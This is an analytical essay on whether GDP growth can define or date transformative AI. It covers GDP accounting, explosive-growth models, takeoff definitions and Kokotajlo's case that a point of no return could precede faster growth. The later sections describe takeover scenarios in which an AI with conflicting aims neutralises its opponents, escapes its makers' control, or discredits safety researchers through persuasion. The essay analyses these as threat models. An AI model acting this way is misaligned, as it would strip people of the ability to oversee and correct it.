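# Whether GDP remains informative under transformative AI

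## What GDP measures, and what counts as transformative AI

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Economists adjust GDP for price changes and use its growth as the main measure of how an economy is doing. Among people who study artificial intelligence (AI), some define the arrival of transformative AI by a rate of growth, some forecast when growth will speed up, and many check large claims about AI against the latest GDP figures. For the world as a whole, they use gross world product (GWP), the sum of all countries' GDP.

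The dispute over whether GDP remains informative under transformative AI arises because AI systems have become much more capable within a few years, above all in programming and mathematics, while rich economies have kept growing at a moderate pace. In December 2026 the OECD, a group of 38 industrialised countries, expected that year's growth to be 2.5% in the United States, 1% in the euro zone and 0.9% in Japan, according to The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026).

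People draw different conclusions from this. Some infer that AI matters far less than its developers claim, since a technology on the scale of the steam engine ought to show up in output. Others think output will rise once firms have reorganised. Still others doubt that GDP is a good measure of AI's effects. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect official statistics to register a transformation only after long lags, because classifications, surveys and even concepts need updating first. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technological progress could speed up enormously while measured growth hardly changed, and that better surveys would not fix this.

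### What goes into the total

A final good goes to a buyer who consumes it, exports it or keeps it as an investment. An intermediate good is one that a producer uses up in making something else. *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), a chapter of the handbook of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American accounts, gives the standard example of a car. The price of a new car already includes its tyres, so adding the tyre maker's sales to the car maker's would count the tyres twice. GDP therefore includes the car but not the sale of tyres to the factory. Leaving out intermediate goods makes the total much smaller. In 2007 the sales of all American industries came to $26.2 trillion and GDP to $14.5 trillion.

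Some AI spending is final and some is intermediate. A household's chatbot subscription is final consumption. A law firm's subscription is an intermediate purchase, and it raises GDP only through what the firm's clients pay. A data centre counts as investment, which is final spending, but statisticians subtract its imported chips because another country produced them.

GDP leaves out some things that people associate with an AI boom. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) excludes capital gains, so a trillion-dollar rise in an AI company's market value adds nothing to GDP by itself. BEA also excludes unpaid housework and care of family members. If a robot took over a household's cooking, GDP would include the sale of the robot but not the value of the meals it made.

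### Prices, quality and productivity

Nominal GDP values output at the prices in effect when people bought it. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes to show the change in quantities. Statisticians seldom observe quantities directly, so they mostly divide spending by a price index, called the deflator. In an example from BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), spending on a product is $14 and its price index is 112, against 100 in the reference year, so real output is $14 ÷ 1.12, or $12.50.

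A change in the deflator therefore changes real output even if nobody buys anything more. In November 2026, for example, BEA raised its estimate of American growth in the third quarter from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3% (The Rio Times, *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*, 2026). Nearly a third of the revision, or a little under 0.3 percentage points, came from updated data on software prices, according to Wolfers in *Everyone Needs to Calm Down About the GDP Situation*. The new data showed lower prices, so the same business spending now represented more software.

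The deflator must also account for improvements in products. When a product gets better but its price stays the same, quality adjustment counts the improvement as a fall in price and a rise in real output. Suppose a laptop costs $1,000 in both years and statisticians judge the second year's model to be twice as good. They record that the price has halved, so each sale adds twice as much to real output.

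It is hard to judge how much of a price change reflects a change in quality. One method compares the prices of identical models from period to period. The hedonic method uses regression to estimate how much of a price difference is associated with memory, speed and other characteristics. BEA acknowledges that no method is perfect in every situation, and that comparing identical models works less well when characteristics, market shares and prices change quickly. AI services change in this way. Coyle and Poquiz note that many systems get much better through fine-tuning and user feedback without a matching change in price.

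Economists who want a measure closer to technology than GDP usually use total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth is the part of output growth that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain. For example, if real output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, and capital earns a third of all income, economists usually calculate capital's contribution as a third of 4% and labour's as two thirds of 1%. These add up to 2 percentage points, leaving TFP growth of 1%.

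A boom in data-centre construction raises output and capital together, so it can increase GDP growth without changing total factor productivity (TFP). But TFP is calculated from real GDP, and Trammell points out that productivity measures therefore share its flaws.

### How many growth rates become one

An economy makes millions of products whose quantities grow at different rates. Chain-weighting turns these rates into a single figure by averaging them, with each product's share of spending as its weight, and it updates the shares each period. In symbols,

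*g* = Σ *s*ᵢ × *g*ᵢ

where *g* is real growth, *s*ᵢ is the share of spending that goes to product *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the growth in that product's quantity.

Real growth is roughly the average of each good's growth rate, weighted by its share of spending. If an economy has two goods, one with 90% of spending that grows by 2% a year and another with 10% that grows by 50%, real growth is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%. If the second good then becomes so cheap that its share falls to 2%, real growth drops to 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 3%, even though the quantities of both goods are still growing as fast as before.

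If the share takes five years to fall that far, the quantity of the second good will have risen almost sevenfold relative to the first, and its relative price must have dropped by about 97%. Buyers will then have so much of it that they will pay very little for more.

The 3% figure is a sensible estimate of how much buyers value the latest year's additions, but it is nearly useless for estimating how fast the second industry is advancing.

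Valuing output at old prices errs in the other direction, because fixed weights tend to overstate growth in the years after the base year. Before 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. In the two-good economy, this method would make the second good 84% of real output after ten years and put measured growth at about 42% a year, even though buyers might by then spend almost nothing on that good. BEA gives this bias as one of its reasons for switching to chain-weighting, which removes the bias but has other failures when new goods keep appearing.

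The official calculation is slightly more elaborate than the formula because statisticians see prices and quantities only at intervals. In an example from BEA's handbook, people buy 10 apples at $0.20 and 30 oranges at $0.10 in the first year, then 20 apples at $0.25 and 20 oranges at $0.20 in the second. At first-year prices, real output grows by 20%. The formula above gives the same result with first-year shares, because apples are 40% of spending and their quantity doubles, while oranges are 60% and their quantity falls by a third. At second-year prices, real output grows by only 5.9%.

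BEA takes the geometric mean of the two results, called a Fisher index, which here is 12.7%. It then multiplies these yearly indexes together to form a chain. The two results are nearly equal when prices and quantities change little between periods, but in a fast-changing economy they can differ as much as they do for the fruit.

### Growth rates and doubling times

BEA reports quarterly US growth as if the pace had lasted a full year, so the 4.3% for the third quarter of 2026 means that output rose by about 1.1% in those three months. The quarterly rates also vary a lot, so one high figure is weak evidence of a lasting change. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts a dip to 0.2% at the end of 2025, three quarters before the 4.3%.

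Converting growth rates into doubling times is helpful for longer periods. Output growing at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 | 2.1 times the start |
| 19% | 4 | 77 times |
| 30% | about 2.6 | about 700 times |

Writers on AI often call growth explosive if it reaches 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Trammell says that 25 years at this pace would, in some sense, open a larger gap than the one between bare subsistence and a middle-class life today.

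### Transformative AI and takeoff

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition does not refer to output, though some writers replace the historical comparison with a growth rate. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from somewhat useful to far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff would last days or months, and a slow one years or decades.

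Takeoff, a change in what AI systems can do, is easily confused with transformation, a change in the world. Transformation might come years after takeoff if firms and governments were slow to use the systems.

Even a transformation that has already happened may be hard to find in economic tables. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of the steam engine, which made the factory system possible. If statisticians of the time had kept tables of what each industry bought and sold, the tables would have shown more steam engines as inputs and more cotton as output, but not the change in how people worked. To see that change, statisticians would have had to count new factories and textile workers in the towns. This is a weaker objection to GDP than it may seem, because more cotton is still more output. But the GDP figure would have come late and would not have explained the increase.

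### Four things GDP might inform us about

Much of the disagreement comes from people using GDP to answer different questions. There are at least four, and a GDP figure can help answer one but not another.

GDP is at best an indirect guide to what AI can do. It reflects what people pay for, so a new ability has little effect on GDP until someone uses it and final buyers pay for the result. The abilities of systems that are not for sale are even harder to infer from GDP. BEA values software that a company develops for its own use at the price of similar products or at the cost of making it. When BEA uses cost, it records two AI systems that cost the same to build at the same value, even if only one can do the work of a research department.

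Human living standards are closer to what GDP was meant to track, and GDP has tracked them well. Trammell grants that someone about to be sent to a random country should almost always hope for one with a higher GDP, though he has doubts about using GDP to compare possible futures.

GDP measures production within a country's borders, regardless of who owns the facilities or receives the income. All the output of a Japanese-owned car factory in the United States counts toward American GDP, although part of the income goes to Japan. A small country with many foreign-owned data centres could therefore report rapid GDP growth while its residents received little of the income.

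When AI systems might cause or enable a catastrophe, or when people might lose control of them, depends on what the most capable systems can do and who is in charge of them. GDP growth would give a useful warning only if it reliably sped up first and the figures arrived in time. Those figures take time to publish and revise. BEA's November 2026 revision came eight weeks after the quarter ended and changed the first estimate by about a quarter of its value, with another estimate due on 23 December.

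Public finances depend much more on nominal GDP than on real GDP, because governments tax incomes and sales in current money and owe most of their debts in it too. A government might have debt equal to 100% of GDP and borrow another 5% of GDP this year. If nominal GDP grows by 5%, the debt ratio stays at 100%, however statisticians split that growth between prices and quantities. If nominal GDP does not grow, the ratio rises to 105%. The revised software prices of 2026 changed the estimate of real growth in the United States but barely changed the amount of money its treasury could tax.

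## The case for using economic growth to date and define AI's arrival

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, or roughly 30% a year, if people used it wherever that was profitable. The definition concerns the growth that the software could cause, so the software would still count as transformative if governments banned it and growth stayed at 3%. Low growth therefore would not prove that transformative AI had yet to arrive.

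In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a test based on actual economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within four years, and that doubling ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. He expects a slow takeoff because someone will probably build a slightly worse system before anyone builds an extremely capable one, and the earlier system would already greatly speed up growth. In his illustration, very powerful AI brings growth of 50% a year some years before incredibly powerful AI brings 100%.

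Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than any past growth, since world growth peaked at about 5% a year around 1960. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" only for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people seldom specify what would count as takeoff having occurred. Christiano's doublings provide a criterion that anyone can check.

Economic growth is appealing as a measure of AI's arrival partly because GDP figures are public and compiled by statisticians with no stake in AI. GDP combines AI's effects on medicine, freight and software in proportion to what buyers pay, so forecasters need not decide which ability matters most. An AI company can hardly fake a doubling of world output, though it can tune a model to a benchmark. Christiano also considers growth a good indicator of other effects, including large military advantages.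 People who disagree about growth can bet on it, and the forecasting site Metaculus has a question based on Christiano's test.

In a 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson agreed that growth is easy to measure. But he chose to track the share of tasks AI could do instead, because bottlenecks might delay any effect on GDP.

### A worked example of Christiano's test

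*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises the problem that AI might improve gradually for years while remaining a tiny part of the economy, and become large enough to matter only when it is nearly transformative. Output would then jump without first doubling over four years, even though the technology had advanced smoothly.

A reply in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* tests this with simple arithmetic. Suppose AI can replace people completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 100, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is also 100, since the total then goes from 200 to 400. Four years earlier, AI output was only about 1 and the total was about 101. AI alone almost doubles the economy in those four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so takeoff is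 slow by Christiano's definition.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI output triples each year. If it grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling of the economy would begin when AI output was just 12.5, and the economy would have grown by only about an eighth over the previous four years, not counting ordinary human growth. The test would classify the takeoff as fast even if the tenfold growth had been perfectly smooth. In this simple economy, the dividing line is just above a tripling of AI output per year.

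### Robots that build robots

The claim that AI should raise growth rests on the limit that the supply of workers places on ordinary economies. Firms can build more machines but not more workers, so as machines accumulate, there are fewer people to run each one, and each additional machine adds less output. AI and robots that could do all human work would remove this limit.

Suppose an economy has *K* robots that make everything, including more robots. Each robot produces *A* units of output a year, and one unit is the effort it takes to build one robot. Total output is then *AK*. People save a share *s* of output, which means putting it into new robots, and a fraction *δ* of the robots wears out each year. The number of robots changes by

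d*K*/d*t* = *sAK* − *δK*

Dividing by *K* gives the growth rate:

*g* = *sA* − *δ*

Output grows at the same rate, since each robot goes on producing as much as before.

If 100 robots can each build two robots in a year of work, and they spend 20% of their effort building robots, they make 40 new ones in a year. Ten wear out, leaving 130. The number of robots grows at a rate of 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3, or 30% a year, without any new inventions.

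Growth depends heavily on how fast robots can copy themselves. If a robot needed two years of work to build another, *A* would be 0.5 and growth would be zero, since new robots would only replace worn-out ones. With the original robots and a saving rate of 40%, growth would be 70%. The equation leaves out land, ores and energy, and it has only one kind of output. Trammell argues that in an economy with many goods, self-replicating robots could make people explosively richer without an explosion in GDP, or cause an explosion in GDP without making people explosively richer.

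Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimate a price threshold for a version of this argument. In their model, people invest in both AI workers and ordinary capital, and technology stays constant. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than about $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is again the share of output saved.

To estimate the cost, they assumed that AI software would be as efficient as the human brain and that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 2023 hardware prices, this came to $15,000 per worker. A saving rate of 20%, which Western countries have often reached, would be enough.

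But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. If the true figure is ten times higher, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save its entire output. Falling hardware prices could offset this. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of about two and a half years, so a tenfold drop would take a little over eight years. However, they left out the cost of robot bodies and the rise in chip prices that such a building boom might cause. They do not strongly endorse the calculation, which is best read as showing that 30% growth does not require absurd inputs.

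### More output, more ideas

The robot economy grows quickly but at a constant rate. Adding research can make that rate rise. Many people can use the same idea at once, so a better robot design improves every robot. An economy with twice as many robots can make twice as much with existing designs and also put twice as many researchers, human or artificial, to work on better ones. The extra output funds more research, which raises output further.

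Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which weakens this loop. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the American economy, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, that 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. At that rate, doubling research effort raises productivity by about 25%. If an economy doubles all its inputs, including researchers, it ends up with 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times the output. Because output more than doubles, each round of reinvestment yields proportionally more than the one before.

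Let *β* be the percentage by which output rises when machines and AI workers increase by 1% and technology stays the same. Growth accelerates if

*β* + 0.32 > 1

If robots can copy every part of production, *β* is 1. Scarce land or minerals would lower it, but growth would keep accelerating as long as *β* stayed above 0.68. In the equations, such growth reaches infinity on a particular date. No physical economy could do that, so the equations must stop applying before then.

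### World history and the flat century

The economist David Roodman fitted a model with this kind of feedback to a single series of world output estimates going back some 10,000 years. The fitted model gives a 50% chance that growth will reach 30% a year by 2043.

In the model, the growth rate doubles each time world output rises about 3.5-fold. Each doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the last, because the economy makes the same 3.5-fold expansion at twice the speed. Leaving out random shocks, the time it takes for growth to rise from *g*₀ to *g*₁ is about

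1.8 × (1/*g*₀ − 1/*g*₁) years

Under the formula, growth takes 20 years to rise from 7% to 30%, which is close to Roodman's median. But 7% is the model's figure for growth in 2020, even though the model was fitted to data up to 2019. Actual world growth had averaged about 3.5% over the previous two decades, and the most advanced economies grew by about 2%. By the same formula, reaching 30% would take about 45 years from 3.5% and 84 years from 2%.

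Davidson made similar corrections to the full model, which includes shocks. The median date for 30% growth moved to about 2075 when he started from 3.5% growth and to 2110 or later when he started from 2%. A model whose forecast moves by decades depending on the starting growth rate cannot be used to date AI's arrival. The early data are also poor, since they include economists' guesses about production in 5000 BC.

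Roodman's overestimate for 2020 points to a broader objection, that AI may not speed up growth because earlier technologies did not. Output per person in the United States and other rich countries has grown by around 2% a year for about a century, even as electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers spread and the number of researchers rose greatly.

The usual explanation is about population. For most of history, more food and housing allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas. From around 1880, however, people in richer countries had fewer children even as incomes rose. Extra output no longer produced extra people, which broke the loop. Research effort kept growing, but ideas were getting harder to find, so this growth only kept productivity rising at a steady pace. On Bloom's estimate, research effort that grows by 3% a year supports productivity growth of about 1%. This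 theory predicts steady growth for the past century and a slowdown as the world's population levels off.

AI could restore the feedback loop between output and the supply of workers, because firms can buy more AI workers with their profits. Electricity and computers made workers more productive, but the supply of workers still depended on births, schooling and migration. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that a typical new technology is unlikely to speed up growth, and they would not expect even fusion power to do so. They make an exception for AI that can do most or all human work.

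This is a good answer to the claim that a century of steady growth rules out faster growth, but it gives less support to a forecast. Davidson concluded that Roodman's model may indicate how strong the loop was when it operated, but cannot be used to predict when AI will restore it. The analogy between AI workers and a growing population would be less convincing if something else, such as institutions, explained economic history. The answer also depends on AI replacing people in nearly all tasks. In weak-link models, the few tasks that still need people can hold back the whole economy.

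### Estimates of the chance of explosive growth

Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth used a range of economic models instead of Roodman's single historical curve. Using the 30% growth threshold, he asked whether AI could make capital a good enough substitute for labour that growth would accelerate again as it once did. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively estimated a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. That condition is the estimate's main weakness as a guide to timing, because growth theory cannot predict when such AI will exist.

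Erdil and Besiroglu set a similar threshold, requiring measured world output to be at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. Besides robot-like accumulation and the ideas feedback, they describe a one-off gain from automation. In one example, AI automates 90% of tasks and makes their results almost free, while people move to the remaining 10%. With moderately strong bottlenecks, output rises a hundredfold. Growth would average 58% a year if this took ten years, but less than 30% if it took more than about 17 and a half.

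The hundredfold figure rests on the generous assumption of practically unlimited AI labour. The same source estimates that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

They then considered nine objections. They thought it unlikely that regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, unreliable AI or faulty statistics would block explosive growth, and very unlikely that the growing difficulty of research, a preference for human-made goods, the record of past technologies or physical limits would.

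Their treatment of scarce inputs shows how much judgement these ratings involve. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one major new constraint, population growth, has appeared in that time. From this record alone, they calculated a 40% chance that another constraint would appear before growth rose tenfold. They then lowered the figure, partly because buildings and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, which leaves room for output to grow about a hundredfold even if people use land no more efficiently.

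Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all economic tasks, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonable. The odds are only roughly even, though each of the nine objections is unlikely to be right, because any one of them could block explosive growth. If each of the five stronger objections had a 15% chance of being right and they were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one was right. But the objections overlap, as the review points out, because intelligence powerful enough to get around one bottleneck can probably get around others.

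Erdil and Besiroglu give two replies to the objection that output statistics are faulty. First, they note that early GDP estimates in large rich countries do not differ systematically from later, better ones, and they cite a calculation that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth from 1995 to 2014. But early and late estimates use the same definition of real GDP, so comparing them cannot reveal the flaws that Trammell finds in that definition. Their second reply is that output statistics are only a proxy, and that the transformation would be just as real if the statistics failed to capture it. This defends the prediction but weakens the case for using GDP to measure the transformation.

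GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI, combines several of these mechanisms. Users specify how much computing it takes to automate each share of tasks, and how easily the economy can build more chips and other capital. The model then simulates investment, automation and output together, with the gains from automation paying for more computing. Growth can speed up greatly in the resulting scenarios, and users can see which assumptions are responsible. The model's main weakness is that nobody has measured its most important input, the amount of computing that would automate the whole economy.

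Forecasts of AI's effect on output differ widely, largely because they assume different AI capabilities. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) compares five published scenarios, which range from a few extra percent of GDP over a decade to explosive growth or human extinction. It finds that the high growth estimates assume AI will match people at nearly all intellectual work and go on to improve itself, while the low ones consider only the abilities of recent models. The two sets of estimates are mostly about the effects of different technologies, so a few years of modest growth would do little to show which is right.

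### Feedback within AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, studied a narrower loop that may already be operating, in which AI systems help to develop better AI systems. They worked out when this help would make progress accelerate even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing stopped growing. Acceleration sustains itself if

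return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. They used a value of 1 for the return to research, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency (how little computing it takes to train a system of a given ability) had both been roughly tripling each year. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimated the last term at 6.5. The middle term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

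Cunningham and colleagues compared two models from the AI company Anthropic to see how close the industry is to the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but the gain would have to be almost twelvefold to reach the threshold. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, although it seems to be strengthening. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the industry further from the threshold.

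Other inputs could reverse the conclusion. One estimate in the paper has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to around 7% per point, which is below the 9%. But research effort may well be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose in a note for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), and say they cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

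Such an acceleration might not show up in GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise output across the economy. AI might improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check, but slowly at work that is harder to judge. AI companies can also pay for more chips without a growing economy, using money from investors and their own revenue, which has been growing about threefold a year.

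*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a further delay. Its model uses a reproduction number, like that of an infection, to compare the strength of the feedback from AI self-improvement with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, each small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1. GDP would respond later still, after firms had put the better systems to work. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that by then people may already have lost most of their chance to influence the outcome.

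## The case that the decisive events could come before growth speeds up

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), Kokotajlo argued that forecasters should try to date the point of no return instead of a jump in growth. He defined this point as the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It might come with an open disaster, but he thought it would probably come earlier, for example when a company finished training a dangerous system or put it to use. Weaker systems might even bring it about years before that. He expected the loss of influence to be gradual and hard to assign to a single day.

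He was partly answering two inferences that people had put to him. Some had said that transformative AI must be at least five years away, since otherwise AI would already be raising world growth a little. Others had said that anyone who thought transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 should give nearly the same chance to growth of 8% a year by 2025. Both inferences depend on the economy visibly speeding up before transformative AI arrives.

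### Two effects, each with its own delay

Kokotajlo treats faster growth as a result of better AI. He doubted that space mining, fusion power or anything else would speed up the world economy within about twenty years, and he expected robots to do so only if AI improved their vision and movement. Forecasting AI from growth would therefore be like forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

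A point of no return would be another result of better AI. But it might require different abilities from the ones that raise growth, and those abilities might act faster or more slowly. In outline:

date growth speeds up = date growth-raising abilities arrive + time they take to spread

date of the point of no return = date dangerous abilities arrive + time they take to act

Suppose AI that can do a third of all jobs arrives in 2030, but firms and regulators need eight years to put it to wide use. AI that can outmanoeuvre its human opponents arrives in 2034 and takes two years to bring about the point of no return, in 2036. Growth speeds up in 2038, two years after that point, even though the useful AI came four years before the dangerous AI. If firms and regulators needed only three years, growth would speed up in 2033 and give three years' warning.

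Kokotajlo argued that anyone who expects the point of no return and the speedup in growth to fall close together must show that the abilities behind them are closely related and the delays similar. This is a good reason not to use growth to date the point of no return, but it doesn't show which comes first. Given the uncertainty about abilities and delays, either could come long before the other, and Kokotajlo accepted that growth might speed up years earlier. To expect the point of no return first, one needs reasons to think that dangerous abilities will arrive early or act quickly.

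One general reason a point of no return could come first is that it takes only one successful route, while a noticeable acceleration, which Kokotajlo put at 9% growth a year or more, requires changes across much of the economy.

### How AI could gain influence before it raises output

Most of the essay's scenarios add more specific reasons. In the simplest one, AI gains all the important abilities at almost the same time. It goes from doing everything badly and expensively to doing everything well and cheaply, and growth doesn't speed up until shortly after the point of no return.

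Political or military influence might also require less than automating an economy does. To speed up world growth, companies would have to design new products and robots, test them, build factories and compete with established firms. Kokotajlo thought that a takeover could be quicker, and noted that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. (Cortés also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox.)

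An AI system whose aims conflicted with people's might only need to stop its opponents from acting, without conquering anything. In 2020 those opponents were a small group of researchers, and the AI could support the many respected people who already considered them paranoid. A company or government that dismissed the risks could also use AI to win the same argument against them, and widespread AI persuasion could make it harder for anyone to agree on what to do.

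Destruction may be easier still. Kokotajlo wrote that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up world growth. His number is doubtful, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but wrecking an economy generally takes fewer resources than making it grow several times faster.

Expensive AI could also influence events before it raises output. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, and AI has to be cheaper than people before it can replace them in ordinary jobs. A system that costs $1 million a day to run would be too expensive for bookkeeping, but a political faction might pay for its advice. Rival superpowers could also keep their best systems secret, and then AI that could raise growth would not be for sale.

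In the last mechanism, AI research moves faster than firms can adopt its results. AI research tools might improve so quickly that, by the time one generation of products had spread through the economy, researchers would have built several better ones, at least one of them dangerous. This scenario depends on the feedback within AI research that Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure.

The takeover scenarios assume AI systems with harmful aims of their own, but the ones about persuasion, secrecy or reckless governments do not. Kokotajlo argued that having several scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen before growth speeds up. This is true, though he gave no probabilities, and the scenarios are not independent. Successful safety research, for instance, would make several of them less likely at once.

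### Five features of a slow takeoff

Christiano's test judges a takeoff by how quickly world output doubles. Kokotajlo proposed defining slowness by the conditions people would face in the period before the first potential point of no return. A takeoff is slower, in his sense, to the extent that it has five features:

- Warning shots, meaning smaller failures of AI systems that people can learn from before a catastrophic one.
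- A variety of AI systems, as opposed to slightly modified copies of one model.
- Widespread concern about the risks of AI.
- Many actors at the forefront of AI, with no single project far ahead.
- A visibly strange world, in which new technologies cause many important changes in quick succession.

Most of these features affect how well people could respond. If every system is built on one model, for example, they all share its flaws. The definition also allows mixed cases, such as a world with many rival developers and no warning shots. But nobody could use it to settle a bet, because people will disagree about how much concern counts as widespread or how strange the world has become.

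Kokotajlo expected the five features to be correlated with Christiano's test, but not strongly. He gave two cases in which they come apart.

In one scenario, takeoff is gradual but growth jumps. Companies invent self-driving cars, robots and other useful systems years before anyone builds an AI capable of taking control, but these inventions take several years to spread. The AI that takes control needs much less time because it only has to neutralise its opponents. People have plenty of warning from research trends, minor failures and very profitable AI products. But world growth stays near 3% until after the point of no return, then jumps to 300% without a period near 30%. By Christiano's test, this takeoff would count as fast.

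AI could be very profitable without affecting growth because the world economy is so large. Sales of $500 billion a year would make AI one of the world's biggest industries but would be less than half a percent of world output, which exceeds $100 trillion.

In the other case, takeoff is fast but growth rises slowly. A government requisitions the country's main computing centres and works with a leading company to train a human-level system on them. The system is worse than people at handling objects but better at science and at predicting human behaviour. It costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so it has little effect on the economy, but it's clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Scarce computing and the remaining safety restrictions then slow further progress, and world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Christiano's test would classify this takeoff as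 slow, although people lost control with almost no warning.

The high price in this example would not keep the system out of ordinary jobs for long. A worker who costs $100,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $50 an hour, so the system is 200 times as expensive. If its price fell by two-thirds each year, it would match the worker's in just under five years. A rise in growth at that point would still come far too late to serve as a warning.

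### Europe in 1700

Kokotajlo uses European conquest as his historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships and coastal forts dominated the oceans. He thought a point of no return had passed, because people outside Europe could have done much less to change this in 1700 than in 1000 or 1500. Yet world output still seemed to be following its ancient trend. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and world growth didn't pick up much until around 1850.

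Christiano once described a slow takeoff as similar to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years. A transfer of power comparable to European colonisation could therefore come well before growth sped up, even in a takeoff that Christiano would call slow.

A commenter objected that growth in the leading countries had sped up much earlier, citing population estimates. These are a rough guide to output in that period, because more food then mostly meant more people.

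| Population growth per year | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

Even the earliest British rate, 0.14% a year, was high by ancient standards. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. Britain's growth rate nearly tripled after 1500, while Europeans were still building their empires.

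Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced country is a better measure than world output. But he used a different series for world output, in which growth first looked unusual in the half-century before 1700, apart from a medieval spike that he attributed to recovery from disasters. He said the point of no return had already passed by then. The commenter answered with a modern equivalent, in which American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, and an observer notices a new trend only at the end. Those doublings imply growth of about 4.7% and then 10.4% a year, which hardly anyone would overlook today. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported him less than he had thought.

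The table only partly supports the commenter. Spain made most of the great conquests of the 16th century, but its population grew hardly any faster in the two centuries after 1500 than in the five before, so anyone watching its growth would have had very little warning. British growth did change, but a population growing by 0.39% a year takes nearly 180 years to double, so people at the time could hardly have noticed. Modern statisticians would be more likely to detect such a change, but only if they studied the right country.

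The analogy has other problems, some of which Kokotajlo raised himself. Colonial history has no clear counterpart to an AI system that escapes its makers' control. European empires also shifted power between groups of people, so the precedent is better evidence that one country could use AI to dominate others before growth sped up than that AI could dominate everyone.

### Kokotajlo's replies to objections

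The most practical objection is that growth is concrete and easy to measure, and that every other indicator of the point of no return is imperfect too. Kokotajlo replied that forecasters should track the right thing even if its definition is less precise, and he was optimistic that they could find better indicators. When critics suggested using the market value of leading AI companies, he agreed that it was significantly better than world output.

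That suggestion came with a second objection, that major commercial uses of AI should precede any point of no return, so their absence in 2020 was evidence that powerful AI was not close. Kokotajlo largely granted this by accepting market value as an indicator. He objected to looking for those uses in world output, where even a very large industry is hard to detect.

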